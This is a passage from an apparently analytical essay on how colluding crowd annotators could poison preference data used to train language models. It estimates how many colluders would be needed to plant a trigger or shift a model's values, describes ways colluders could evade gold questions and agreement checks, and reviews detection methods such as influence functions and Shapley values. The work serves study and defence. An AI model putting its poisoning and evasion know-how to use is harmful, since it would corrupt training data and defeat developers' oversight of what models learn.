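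However, the 80% figure describes Anthropic's early data as a whole, and the company did not publish a separate figure for harmlessness. The red team is probably a better guide, because most of the harmlessness comparisons seem to come from the 17,739 conversations its members held with one model. If 50 people supplied equal shares of 80% of the comparisons, each supplied 672, or 1.6% of the total. Reaching 5% would take four of them, and reaching 0.5% would take about a third of one person's comparisons.

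These estimates also assume that the colluders are among the busiest workers. The other 274 members of the red team would have supplied about 31 comparisons each, and it would take 69 of them to reach 5%.

This takes little work. Red-team workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, and each produced about 2.4 usable comparisons. At that rate, producing 5% of the dataset would take at most 90 hours, or a little over two weeks of full-time work. Producing the 0.5% that corrupted the reward model would take about nine hours.

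Colluders who wanted to avoid suspicion might label most comparisons honestly. If they used a quarter of their labels for the attack, reaching 5% would take five of the 20 busy workers instead of two, or 13 of the 50 red-team workers instead of four. One busy worker could still reach 0.5% alone, but it would take two red-team workers.

Finding partners would not have been difficult, because the select workers shared a Slack channel where Anthropic discussed hard cases with them. Anthropic also retrained its models about once a week on new data. An average select worker from Mechanical Turk supplied about 5.5% of each week's comparisons, so one person could have exceeded the 5% threshold in a weekly batch. But the threshold may not apply to these batches, because they were about helpfulness and the model also learned from everything Anthropic had collected before.

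Headcount alone can make a pool of annotators look several times safer than it is, because a minority of them may supply most of the labels. In a pool of 10,000 people who share the work equally, 500 people would supply 5% of the labels and 50 would supply 0.5%. Recruiting 500 people without anyone reporting it would be very difficult. But if the pool were as uneven as Anthropic's red team, where about 15% of workers supplied 80% of the data, 94 of the busiest people would be enough for 5%, and ten for 0.5%.

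### If a fixed number of labels is enough

Souly and colleagues' trigger attack took about 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the dataset's size. Nobody has shown that 250 preference comparisons would do the same, but if they did, the size of the pool would hardly matter.

The coalition size would depend on how many comparisons each person labels. The average PRISM annotator made 18, so supplying 250 would take 14 people. Community Alignment had more than twice as many annotators, but it would take only four of them because each made about 65 comparisons. Two average MultiPref annotators could supply 250, and so could one busy member of Anthropic's red team. In a pool of 10,000 people, it would take 13 if they labelled 20 comparisons each and one if they labelled 500.

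A company would protect itself better against an attack like this by dividing the same work among more people than by hiring more people to produce more data.

### What a value shift would take

The number of colluders needed to plant a trigger is a poor guide to the number needed to shift a model's values, because on a question such as family duty the colluders' labels have to outweigh honest ones.

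When honest annotators favour the family-first answer by 60 to 40, colluders recruited at random must supply a sixth of the labels on the topic to produce a tie. With β at 1 and a starting model that has no preference, this shifts the trained model by ten percentage points, from 60% to 50%. With β at 0.25, about 6% of the labels is enough for a ten-point shift, from about 84% to 74%.

The table converts these shares into people. In the first two Anthropic rows, the colluders are among the busiest workers, who split that group's work equally. The invented pools average 100 labels per person. The one-sixth column assumes that every annotator sees the same mix of topics.

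| Pool | 0.5% of labels | 5% of labels | One sixth of labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 20 people with 80% | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Anthropic, 50 people with 80% | 1 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| InstructGPT, 40 equal contractors | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| MultiPref, 227 equal annotators | 2 | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| PRISM, 1,500 equal annotators | 8 | 75 | 250 | 14 |
| Community Alignment, 3,603 equal annotators | 19 | 181 | 601 | 4 |
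| Invented team of 300, equal | 2 | 15 | 50 | 3 |
| Invented pool of 10,000, equal | 50 | 500 | 1,667 | 3 |
| Invented pool of 10,000, as uneven as the red team | 10 | 94 | 313 | 1 |

For a ten-point shift on a question that divides people 60 to 40, a reasonable estimate is therefore about 5–11 people for a 2022 pool like Anthropic's and about 300–1,700 for an evenly assigned pool of 10,000. With β at 0.25, the estimates drop to 2–4 people for the Anthropic pools and about 115–610 for the larger one. These figures all come from the simple Bradley–Terry calculation, and no experiment has tested them on a language model.

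The estimates for large pools could also be far too high, because companies may not spread questions about values across all their annotators. OpenAI may have more than ten thousand contractors in total, but Project Lily has hundreds. If a team of 300 handled all the comparisons about family duty, 50 people could supply a sixth of the labels. If 20 specialists handled them, four would be enough, however many other people the company employed.

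MultiPref shows how much the assignment of work matters. Its annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs, and when Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined a small sample of these disagreements, 16% involved the safety of the answers. If the sample is representative, annotators disagreed over safety on about 650 of the 10,461 pairs, which received about 2,600 labels in total.

A sixth of those labels is about 435, which three average annotators could supply if they judged only the relevant pairs. But if every annotator judged the same mix of pairs, each would have only about 11 or 12 of the relevant labels, and supplying 435 would take 38 people. A company could therefore change the required coalition size more than tenfold for the same dataset and attack by changing which annotators judge which pairs.

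Colluders can also only choose among the answers they are given. An annotator who wants a model to favour traditional values, such as religious belief and respect for custom, can't vote for them if every answer is secular. The Community Alignment researchers found that when they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained one that favoured traditional values. When they asked the model for four answers that represented different values, the figure rose to 60%.

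They then tested how well models could learn from each kind of data. They took prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge always pick the answer closest to a chosen value, which is equivalent to a coalition of all the annotators. They trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on these choices, using several standard methods, including DPO. The judge then compared the trained models with the originals on the chosen value. Models trained on ordinary answers did little better than chance, while those trained on deliberately varied answers won about 70–90% of the time.

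This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing collusion on values. It suggests that when annotators see only ordinary answers, even the whole pool may be unable to cause some value shifts. Varied answers make such shifts possible for both honest minorities and colluders. If 250 relevant labels were enough, and annotators could promote traditional values on any prompt with a suitable answer, supplying those labels would take 26 average Community Alignment annotators with ordinary answers, or seven with varied ones. The researchers did not test how the models would change if only some of the annotators favoured the chosen value.

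## Do annotators collude, and is it noticed?

People who do paid tasks online sometimes collude, but in the documented cases they did it to save effort or earn more money. There seems to be no public case of annotators coordinating their labels to change a language model's values. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because outsiders rarely see which annotator gave which label, and a company that uncovered such a scheme would have little reason to announce it.

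### Copying to save effort

The best evidence of collusion comes from confessions. KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014), in *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, studied 123 people who rated about 20 products from 1 to 10 for a large e-commerce company. Afterwards, 36 admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people. They wanted to get paid without doing the work. Typically, one member rated the products and the others copied the scores, with small changes to avoid detection.

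Few people would falsely confess to cheating, so the collusion almost certainly happened. The study is much weaker evidence of how common collusion is. The sample overrepresents colluders, and there were no known cases in the parts of the surveys that the company kept private. The company insisted on anonymity because it did not want its customers to learn that such surveys contain colluders. AI companies may likewise not want their customers to learn about colluding annotators.

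These colluders were not trying to promote any product, and on average their scores were close to everyone else's. They still distorted the results, because eleven copies of one person's opinion were each counted as a separate opinion. For at least half the products, collusion moved the average rating by 5.3% or more, and by almost 18% in the worst case.

Copying could also shift a model's values by accident. Suppose 40 annotators would split 24 to 16 in favour of the family-first answer to a question about family duty. If five of the 24 instead copy a colleague who chose the career-first answer, that answer wins 21 to 19, even though none of the five cared which answer won.

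### Workers who talk to each other

Colluders need a way to find each other, and many online workers already have one. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (Gray, Ali and colleagues, 2016) combined surveys and data from four platforms with interviews of more than 100 workers in India. The workers helped each other open accounts and collect pay, shared tips about good tasks, and did some tasks together.

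In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (2016), Yin, Gray and colleagues then tried to map which Mechanical Turk workers talked to each other. They paid workers a dollar each to answer questions and record their links to other workers. In 2015, 10,354 people took part, probably most of the active workforce. Only 13.4% had a recorded link to anyone else, and half of those had only one or two. But 994 people belonged to a single network, in which a message could in principle pass from any member to any other.

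The true share of workers who communicate is probably higher than 13.4%, because two workers had to exchange nicknames before they could record a link. About 59% of all workers said they used at least one online forum. In a much smaller survey of 59 workers, *Lessons Learned from an Experiment in Crowdsourcing Complex Citizen Engineering Tasks* (2014) found that 60% regularly used one particular forum.

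Most of this communication was harmless. Workers mainly discussed which tasks were worth doing and which employers to trust. In the smaller study, some workers asked others how to approach particular questions, and the others replied only that the employer might not approve.

Yin and colleagues also looked for groups in which every member was linked to every other member. The largest had 6 to 16 members, depending on the forum. A group that size could have been enough to shift a model's values in 2022, when doing so in a pool like Anthropic's might have taken 5–11 colluders. It would be far too small in a pool of 10,000 annotators with evenly assigned work, where the estimate was 300–1,700.

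Today's annotators may not need an outside forum. According to Cox, contractors on OpenAI projects have Slack channels where they ask each other for advice, as Anthropic's select workers did in 2022.

### Sharing the answers to hidden tests

Companies often check workers with gold questions, which look like ordinary tasks but have a known correct answer. A worker who gets too many wrong loses the job. This check depends on workers not knowing which questions are gold. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) investigated what would happen if workers pooled information to identify the gold questions.

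One simulation of this collusion used the records of 336 people who had labelled political texts. If everyone colluded and answered carefully only when a question was probably a gold question, they could finish in as little as a fifth of the time and still pass a test that required 70% accuracy. With a second set of records, from 230 people, collusion saved about half the time. But if only 10% of the workers took part, they would save almost no time.

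Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues tested 244 people and gave some of them reliable warnings about which questions were gold. The warned workers spent longer on the gold questions but did not neglect the others, and their average accuracy per page was 87%, compared with 79% for workers without warnings. However, they knew the warnings came from the person who had set the task, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would. The study therefore shows that workers could defeat gold questions together, but not that they commonly do.

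### Accounts for sale

A single person can also imitate a group. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, describes workers who use several accounts to give the same random answer. An honest worker on the same task then appears to disagree with the majority and may be disadvantaged.

A black market in annotator accounts would make collusion easier. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes people buying and selling access to Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar companies, which offer paid data annotation and AI training work. Outlier and similar companies pay different rates in different countries, so a European account can be worth a lot to someone elsewhere. Some of the sellers are scammers, and the reported motive is higher pay, but the market still weakens any protection that relies on counting accounts.

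In the earlier example, a limit of five labels per person on family duty raised the smallest coalition to 24 people. If the company can enforce the limit only per account, one person with 24 accounts could take the place of that coalition. The company's records would show 24 annotators, perhaps in several countries, who had apparently reached the same view independently.

### When many annotators ask the same chatbot

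In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" in a group of thousands had been caught. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

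There is good evidence that some contractors do this, including internal documents, several interviews and a statement from an employer, but it does not establish how many. It is also unclear whether the dismissed contractors used AI to choose between answers or only to write text.

If annotators ask a chatbot which answer is better, they can have the same effect as a coalition without agreeing to anything. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but annotators who consult the same chatbot are likely to make the same mistakes.

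Suppose again that honest annotators prefer the family-first answer by 60 to 40. If one in six secretly consults a chatbot that always chooses career, the result is a tie, just as with deliberate colluders, and panels would not prevent it. If the chatbot chose career only 70% of the time, one in three annotators would have to use it to produce a tie.

A company looking for conspirators would find no messages or payments, because these annotators may never have heard of each other. The chatbot's developers would have the most influence over the labels, probably without knowing it. If the chatbot were an earlier version of the model being trained, the labels could reinforce the model's existing leanings.

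These calculations may exaggerate the problem, because annotators could phrase their questions differently or use different chatbots. Nobody seems to have measured how often annotators rely on AI for value-laden comparisons, or how closely their answers then agree.

### Sabotage and persuasion

Cox also spoke to a contractor who had helped train models for various AI companies and admitted to sabotage. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, but was not sure it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too. This is direct testimony that an annotator has tried to damage AI models, but it comes from a single anonymous source who acted alone and did not describe wanting to promote any particular values.

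One hostile person can do more harm in an open project than at an annotation company, because the company can remove an account and discard its labels. OODA Loop's *How a lone hacker shredded the myth of crowdsourcing* (2016) recounts how someone attacked a crowdsourced project for no more than a couple of hours in total, doing the most damage by driving away other participants.

Someone who wanted to influence annotators could also try to persuade them openly. A short proposal on a public internet forum suggests doing this to make AI safer, with online adverts that target annotators and link to guides on how their choices affect models and why caution can matter. Its author admits that it would be difficult or impossible to verify whether annotators had changed their behaviour, and that annotators might see the campaign as ideological interference.

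No one appears to have run such a campaign, and it would not be collusion if annotators considered the arguments and then judged independently. But the proposal is evidence that people outside the companies see annotators as a way to influence a model's values. Someone who cared less about the public good could use adverts in the same way.

### Rigged votes

People who have a stake in a rating sometimes try to rig it. In 2004, a technical error on Amazon's Canadian site revealed the identities of thousands of book reviewers. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) recounts that many anonymous reviews turned out to be by the writers' friends and family or by competitors. The public found out by accident, which suggests that similar schemes can go unnoticed for a long time.

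Rankings of language models now create a similar temptation, because high positions bring publicity, funding and customers, and many rankings depend on public votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily dishonest voters could change one, using more than 100,000 stored votes on 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Manipulating fewer than 2% of the votes could raise many models by two or three places. With up to 10,000 added votes, some rose by as many as 20 places.

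Voters could also rig the ranking while voting honestly. They write their own prompts, so they can choose subjects on which their favourite model does well and then vote for whichever answer is better. When Fleisig and colleagues added votes on prompts in Hungarian, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. With this method, as few as 500 extra prompts could change some models' positions.

Annotators who write prompts might be able to do something similar. A group that wanted a model to put family first could keep writing prompts about cases where nearly everyone would agree that family should come first, such as a dying parent who has nobody else. The labels would all be honest, so checking them would reveal nothing wrong, but the model might learn to favour family in less clear-cut cases too. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model's values.

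The number of manipulated votes needed rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, as it does when colluding annotators have to outweigh honest ones on the same topic. At that rate, manipulating a ranking with five million votes would take 100,000 votes (2%), which few groups could supply by hand. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate a live ranking. Their work is strong evidence that people have a motive and a method for manipulating rankings, but it doesn't show that anyone has done so, let alone that annotators have colluded.

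### Organising for better pay

Annotators also coordinate in ways unrelated to false labels. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the Data Labelers Association in Kenya campaigns for the poorly paid workers behind AI. In the United States, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* documents complaints about low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for judging work.

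A company should not treat membership of such a group as a sign of collusion. Members can campaign together for better pay and still judge each pair of answers independently. They could also campaign publicly for different guidelines, for instance because they think a model misrepresents their country. This might change the model's values, but the company would know about the campaign and could refuse. Members would be colluding if they agreed in advance which answers to choose, however good their cause.

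Poor working conditions may also encourage the kinds of collusion researchers have documented. Time pressure gives annotators more reason to copy a colleague or ask a chatbot, and low wages give them more reason to rent out their accounts. Better pay and more realistic deadlines might prevent some collusion without anyone having to detect it.

### What can detection catch?

Gold questions are good at catching people who answer at random or always choose the worst answer. They are much less useful against a group that wants to shift a model's values, because each one needs a correct answer that nobody disputes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using preference comparisons with highly certain answers as gold questions for language-model data. Colluders who care about family duty could answer all of these honestly and coordinate only on questions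 without an agreed answer.

Using more gold questions is also expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the work. They found that colluders had more difficulty identifying gold questions when a few people did most of the tasks. But concentrating the work like this would also let a smaller coalition shift the model's values.

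A company could look for annotators who disagree with their colleagues unusually often. This is difficult because honest people also disagree often. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Suppose that an annotator always favours career over family in questions about family duty, which make up 5% of the work, and judges everything else honestly. If honest annotators favour family by 60 to 40, two honest annotators will agree on 52% of these questions, while the colluder will agree with an honest annotator on 40%. Across all topics, this lowers the colluder's agreement rate by only 0.6 percentage points, say from 63% to 62.4%. Distinguishing this difference from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 26,000 of the colluder's comparisons, whereas the average MultiPref annotator made 184.

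If the company looked only at family duty, about 70 comparisons would be enough. But about 2% of honest annotators, or some 230 people in a pool of 10,000, would also disagree this often by chance. The company would also flag anyone who sincerely believed careers should usually come first.

Other methods look for annotators whose answers are suspiciously similar. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues subtracted each product's average score from everyone's ratings, then flagged pairs of people whose remaining scores rose and fell together. This caught about 95% of the known colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not confessed. They had either colluded without admitting it or happened to share someone's tastes. Counting each group as a single rater reduced the typical distortion in a product's average from 5.3% to 0.7%.

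This method works best on people who copy nearly everything. But KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that people who want to promote a product usually give ordinary ratings to most products and extreme ones to a few targets. Annotators trying to shift a model's values would probably do the same, so their work would look independent on most topics.

Detection also depends on assumptions about how honest people behave. Song and colleagues designed a method that estimates the probability that each pair of workers colluded. They applied it to four public datasets under different assumptions about workers who don't collude. The table gives the number of pairs it flagged.

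| Task | Pairs of workers | If everyone is equally accurate | If some people are more accurate | If accuracy also depends on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 741 | 446 | 305 | 0 |
| Spotting ducks | 1,310 | 967 | 1,300 | 301 |
| Judging the mood of tweets | 1,005 | 494 | 740 | 445 |
| Judging the relevance of documents | 688 | 326 | 227 | 198 |

In the bird dataset, 60% of pairs look like colluders under one assumption and none do under another. In the duck dataset, the last figure rose from 301 to 878 after Song and colleagues gave the method the share of photographs that contained ducks. Nobody knows how many of these workers colluded. Questions about values would be even harder, since the method would have to account for people who agree because they share a religion or political outlook.

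Two annotators also have to judge many of the same comparisons before anyone can tell whether they agree too often. Suppose two annotators judged the same 20 questions about family duty and both chose career every time. This would be unlikely to happen by chance, since two honest annotators from a pool split 60 to 40 would agree on all 20 about once in 480,000 times.

Preference datasets rarely have this much overlap. Four people judged each pair of answers in MultiPref, but if its creators had assigned the pairs at random, two average annotators would have had only two or three in common. If only one person judges each pair, there is no overlap. A company that wanted to detect collusion could give groups of annotators the same pairs, although it would have to pay for more labels or cover fewer prompts.

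The research survey on crowdsourcing describes methods that represent workers as points in a network and learn which ones resemble known colluders. *SERENE* (2024) gives the same task to several workers and looks for two groups that consistently disagree. It detected collusion with a success rate above 98% and identified the colluders with 90–95% accuracy even when they were in the majority.

Those results are for tasks whose answers can be right or wrong. On questions about family duty, two groups that consistently disagree might be colluders and honest annotators, or religious and secular annotators.

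**Speed and style.** People who skip their work often finish too quickly. When reviewers on OpenAI's projects suspect AI use, they look for this speed, repeated words and telltale punctuation. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and not to use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable.

These signs are much less informative about preference comparisons, because an annotator who clicks on the answer a chatbot recommended leaves no prose to examine. Checco and colleagues also warn that speed checks can penalise honest people who work fast. Colluders who want to shift a model's values have no particular reason to hurry, so these checks may miss them.

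*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) states that collusion is impossible to detect without known correct answers. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues detected it without such answers, but they could measure how well their method worked only because people had confessed. The 2021 paper suggests that a platform could pay extra for some signal of workers' actual effort. This would expose people who copied, but annotators who wanted to change a model's values might read both answers carefully before choosing the one they had agreed on.

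## Can a model's behaviour be traced to individual annotators?

A company can look for collusion by searching the labels for suspicious patterns. It can also start from something the trained model does, such as advising a man to go home to his ailing father, and work out whose labels made that behaviour more likely. If it could do this accurately for every annotator, it could use its own data to estimate the smallest number of colluding annotators needed to shift the model's values, instead of relying on figures from experiments on other models.

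### Retraining without one annotator

The most direct method is to train the model twice, once on all the data and once without one annotator's labels, and compare the two models on the chosen value measure. Doing this for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators would take 228 training runs.

*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023) reports a small test on a model that locates objects in images. The experimenters sorted the annotators into groups of one to three people and left out each group in turn. The model did best without the largest group, which had supplied 38% of the annotations, scoring 44.1 on a standard accuracy measure. It scored 42.4 and 42.6 without two smaller groups. The experimenters suspect that some annotators drew their boxes imprecisely.

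The effect of one annotator in a large pool is much harder to measure this way, because it can be smaller than the variation between training runs. Suppose the share of family-first replies typically varies by one percentage point between runs, and leaving out one annotator lowers it by 0.1 points. It would take about 800 runs with the annotator and 800 without for that difference to be twice its standard error.

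### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing a label without any retraining. It measures how the finished model would change if one label counted for slightly more in training, and then extrapolates to removing the label altogether. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply the standard formula to reward models. The influence of label i on a quantity f is

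influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ)

θ is the model's parameters after training. The loss on label i, ℓ_i, is large when the model gives the rejected answer the higher score. Its gradient, ∇ℓ_i, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, which shows which way the label pulls the model. The Hessian, H, is a table of second derivatives of the average loss over all the data, and it measures how firmly the data hold the parameters in place. Multiplying the gradient by the Hessian's inverse, H⁻¹, converts the label's pull into a movement of the parameters, which is large in directions that the other labels barely constrain. ∇f lists how f changes with each parameter, and the raised T means multiplying this list by the list of parameter movements, item by item, and adding up the products. Removing one of n labels changes f by about −1/n times its influence.

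For the pair of answers that 100 annotators judge 73 to 27, the only parameter is the gap in reward. H is 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.197. The gradient is −0.27 for a vote for A and 0.73 for a vote for B. The formula predicts that removing one vote for A will lower the gap by 0.0137 and removing one vote for B will raise it by 0.0370. Refitting the model without that vote lowers the gap by 0.0138 and raises it by 0.0377, respectively.

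In a language model, H would have as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers approximate it. Min and colleagues also compressed each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took about 11 hours, and calculating all the influences then took 92 seconds.

They tested the method on a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. They trained it on 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, after flipping some labels to favour longer answers (6.6% of labels) or more flattering ones (4.2%). For f, they used the model's loss on a separate set of comparisons without that bias. A flipped label ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery, where guessing would give 50%. Then they looked for length bias in Anthropic's original labels. Survey participants judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious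 labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

This is good evidence that influence estimates can find biased labels in real preference data, but the method did worse on the flattery test, which is closer to a question of values. About 50 examples were enough for the comparison set, but the success rate fell to 62% when Min and colleagues took them from a different dataset. A company investigating family duty would therefore need a few dozen comparisons on that subject with labels it trusted, and choosing them would require a judgment about values.

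Min and colleagues scored labels without grouping them by annotator. Averaging each person's scores could make dishonest annotators easier to spot. If scores for flipped and honest labels followed bell curves of the same width, a 71% success rate would put the averages of the two curves about 0.8 standard deviations apart. The average of 25 flipped labels would then be almost four standard errors from the honest average. But if the same person had also given 475 honest labels, their overall average would move by less than one standard error. The company would therefore have to look at each topic separately, as with agreement rates.

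Influence functions also work for DPO, in which labels train the language model directly. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the crudest approximation, which leaves out H and compares gradients. Even so, scoring 5,000 preference comparisons for a model with one billion parameters took ten hours on a high-end graphics processor. A faster substitute took five minutes, and 70–77% of its selections matched those of the slower method. They also found that a comparison that helps one model can harm another, so a company would have to recalculate its annotators' influence for each new model.

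The closest test on individual people comes from an older paper, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). Koh, Ang and colleagues studied MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 pairs of sentences that agree, contradict each other or do neither. They estimated each crowdworker's influence by adding up the influences of the examples that worker had written, then checked the estimates by retraining the model without some workers' examples. The estimated ranking of workers roughly matched the actual one, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 (1 would be perfect). The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. Some workers improved the model on one kind of text and made it worse on another.

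The model was very simple and gave the right answer only about half the time, so this is weak evidence about modern language models. Koh and colleagues also studied a medical dataset whose labels came from simple rules that people wrote. Each rule always gave the same answer, and influence did grow with the number of labels. Annotators who agreed to always choose career over family would probably behave more like these rules than like the MultiNLI workers.

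### Shapley values

Testing one annotator at a time can miss the influence of annotators who judge the same comparisons. Suppose Dina alone judges ten comparisons about family duty. Emil, Farah and Goran all judge another 30, and the company trains on the majority's choice. All four always choose the family-first answer. If Dina switched to the career-first answer, ten results would change. If only Emil switched, none would change, because Farah and Goran would outvote him. If Emil and Farah both switched, all 30 would change.

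The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, takes such combinations into account. It is the average difference a person makes when people join a group one by one in random order. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, give the formula for n contributors:

φ_i = sum over every group S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

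Here |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what the group achieves. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is the difference i then makes.

In the example, v is the number of results that change. Dina always adds ten, so her Shapley value is ten. Emil adds 30, but only when he is the second of the three panel members to join, which happens a third of the time. His value is therefore 30/3, or ten, and the same is true for Farah and Goran. The four values add up to 40, the number of results that all four could change together.

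Calculating Shapley values directly takes a training run for every possible group of annotators, or more than a million runs for 20 annotators. Researchers often reduce the number of runs by sampling the groups. For DPO and similar methods, Tamine and colleagues found a method that needs only one run per contributor. They train a separate model on each contributor's data, measure how much it changes the log-probability of each answer, and add up the changes to predict the result for any group.

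Tamine and colleagues treated whole datasets as contributors, and the shortcut would probably work less well for individual annotators, who may have supplied only a few dozen labels each. The shortcut also describes a model trained on one contributor's data after another, whereas companies usually pool the data. If two contributors each favour A by 73 to 27, pooling their labels leaves the gap in reward at 1.0, but training on one and then the other raises it to 2.0. The Shapley values also changed when Tamine and colleagues scored the results with a different reward model. An annotator's Shapley value for helpfulness might therefore be a poor guide to their influence on questions of family.

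### Models with a separate component for each annotator

A company could also design its reward model to learn each annotator's judgments separately. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes networks that treat each annotator's perspective as a separate task. Typically, most of the network is shared and learns to represent the text, while each annotator has a separate output that learns how that person would label it. The company can then remove a person from the combined score by leaving out their output, without retraining.

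However, this removes only part of the person's influence, because their labels also helped train the shared part of the network. Each output also needs enough data to learn from. *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024) reports relatively poor results on a dataset about emotions, where some people had supplied far more labels than others and agreement was low. Preference data on values may have both problems. The designs that best predicted individuals' labels were not the best at predicting the majority's, so a reward model that is easy to trace may not be the one a company would prefer.

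### From scores to a coalition

Any of these methods could help estimate the minimum coalition size. If the threshold were a drop of ten percentage points in the share of family-first advice, the company would estimate how far each annotator could lower that share by relabelling their own comparisons. It would then add annotators to the coalition, starting with the largest estimate, until the estimates summed to ten points. To check the result, it would relabel the coalition's comparisons, retrain the model several times and measure the actual drop.

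Suppose the five highest estimates are 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9 and 1.2 points. The first four add up to 9.8 and all five to 11, so the estimated coalition has five members. When the company retrains the model with all five annotators' work relabelled, family-first advice falls by 12.4 points. Relabelling only the top four's work lowers it by 10.3 points, and relabelling only the top three's lowers it by 8.2. The minimum is therefore at most four, but the company can't rule out three, because a different group of three might be enough.

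Huang and colleagues used essentially this procedure to find two votes whose removal changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. They confirmed the change by recalculating the ranking without those votes, but they warn that their search can miss other sets of votes that would also change the ranking. Using AI judges instead of people did not make rankings consistently more robust. In a version of Chatbot Arena with AI judges, removing nine of 49,938 votes changed the leader.

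Checking a ranking of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer, but testing each coalition of annotators would mean retraining a reward model and then a language model. A company could therefore test only a few coalitions.

### Why a smaller coalition may exist

Most influence estimates are for the effect of removing a label, but colluders would switch labels instead. In the 73-to-27 example, removing one vote for A lowers the gap by 0.014, while switching it to B lowers the gap by 0.050. Under the Bradley–Terry model, switching a label has about 1/(1 − p) times the effect of removing it, where p is the probability the reward model gave that label. If p is 95%, switching has about 20 times the effect.

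A ranking based on removal therefore puts annotators with surprising labels near the top. Conventional annotators, whose labels the model predicts easily, can rank too low even though they could do just as much damage by switching their labels. To find the smallest coalition, the company should estimate the effect of switching labels from the start.

The combined effect of several votes also isn't the sum of their individual effects. In the same example, the formula predicts that removing 20 of the 27 votes for B will raise the gap by 0.74. The true figure is 1.35, because each vote for B matters more when fewer are left.

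Koh and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. For each of five datasets, they removed 1,700 groups of examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. The estimates were usually too small, but they ranked the groups accurately, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. That is encouraging for a company that retrains to check a suspected coalition, because it needs the right ranking more than the right size. But the models were simple, and they also constructed artificial cases in which the estimates had the wrong sign.

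Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove that choosing the individuals with the largest effects can fail even in linear regression, and even when every individual effect is known exactly. One reason is that similar data points can hide each other's importance. The leverage of a data point, h, measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. If c identical points each have leverage h, removing all of them has

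c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For four points with a leverage of 0.2, this is 16 times. Annotators who share a rare opinion might behave similarly. Removing one of four would change little, because the other three would still express the opinion, but removing all four would eliminate it from the data.

Hu and colleagues also describe cases in which the two most influential points partly cancel out, so removing both has less effect than removing one. They found that recalculating every point's influence after each choice helps, but takes longer. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) studies failures that can arise without an adversary, in ordinary data where removing a very small fraction would change the conclusion.

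Recalculating doesn't solve the whole problem. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) explains that a search that adds one member at a time never drops an earlier choice, so it fails if its first choice doesn't belong to the best group. In the panel example, the search would start with Dina, the only person who can change any result alone. It would then have to add two more members to change at least 30 results, although Emil and Farah could do that by themselves. Shapley values would not reveal this either, because all four people have the same value.

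### Removing the least consistent annotators

Researchers can also check how much the labels depend on particular annotators by removing some of them and looking at the labels that remain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts, each rated for harm by 100 people on a scale of 0 to 100.

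The researchers wanted to know whether people rate harm consistently within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they calculated the variance of the ratings within a theme and divided it by the variance expected in a random sample of the same number of that person's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency and split the annotators at the median. Then they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of the five rated it above 50.

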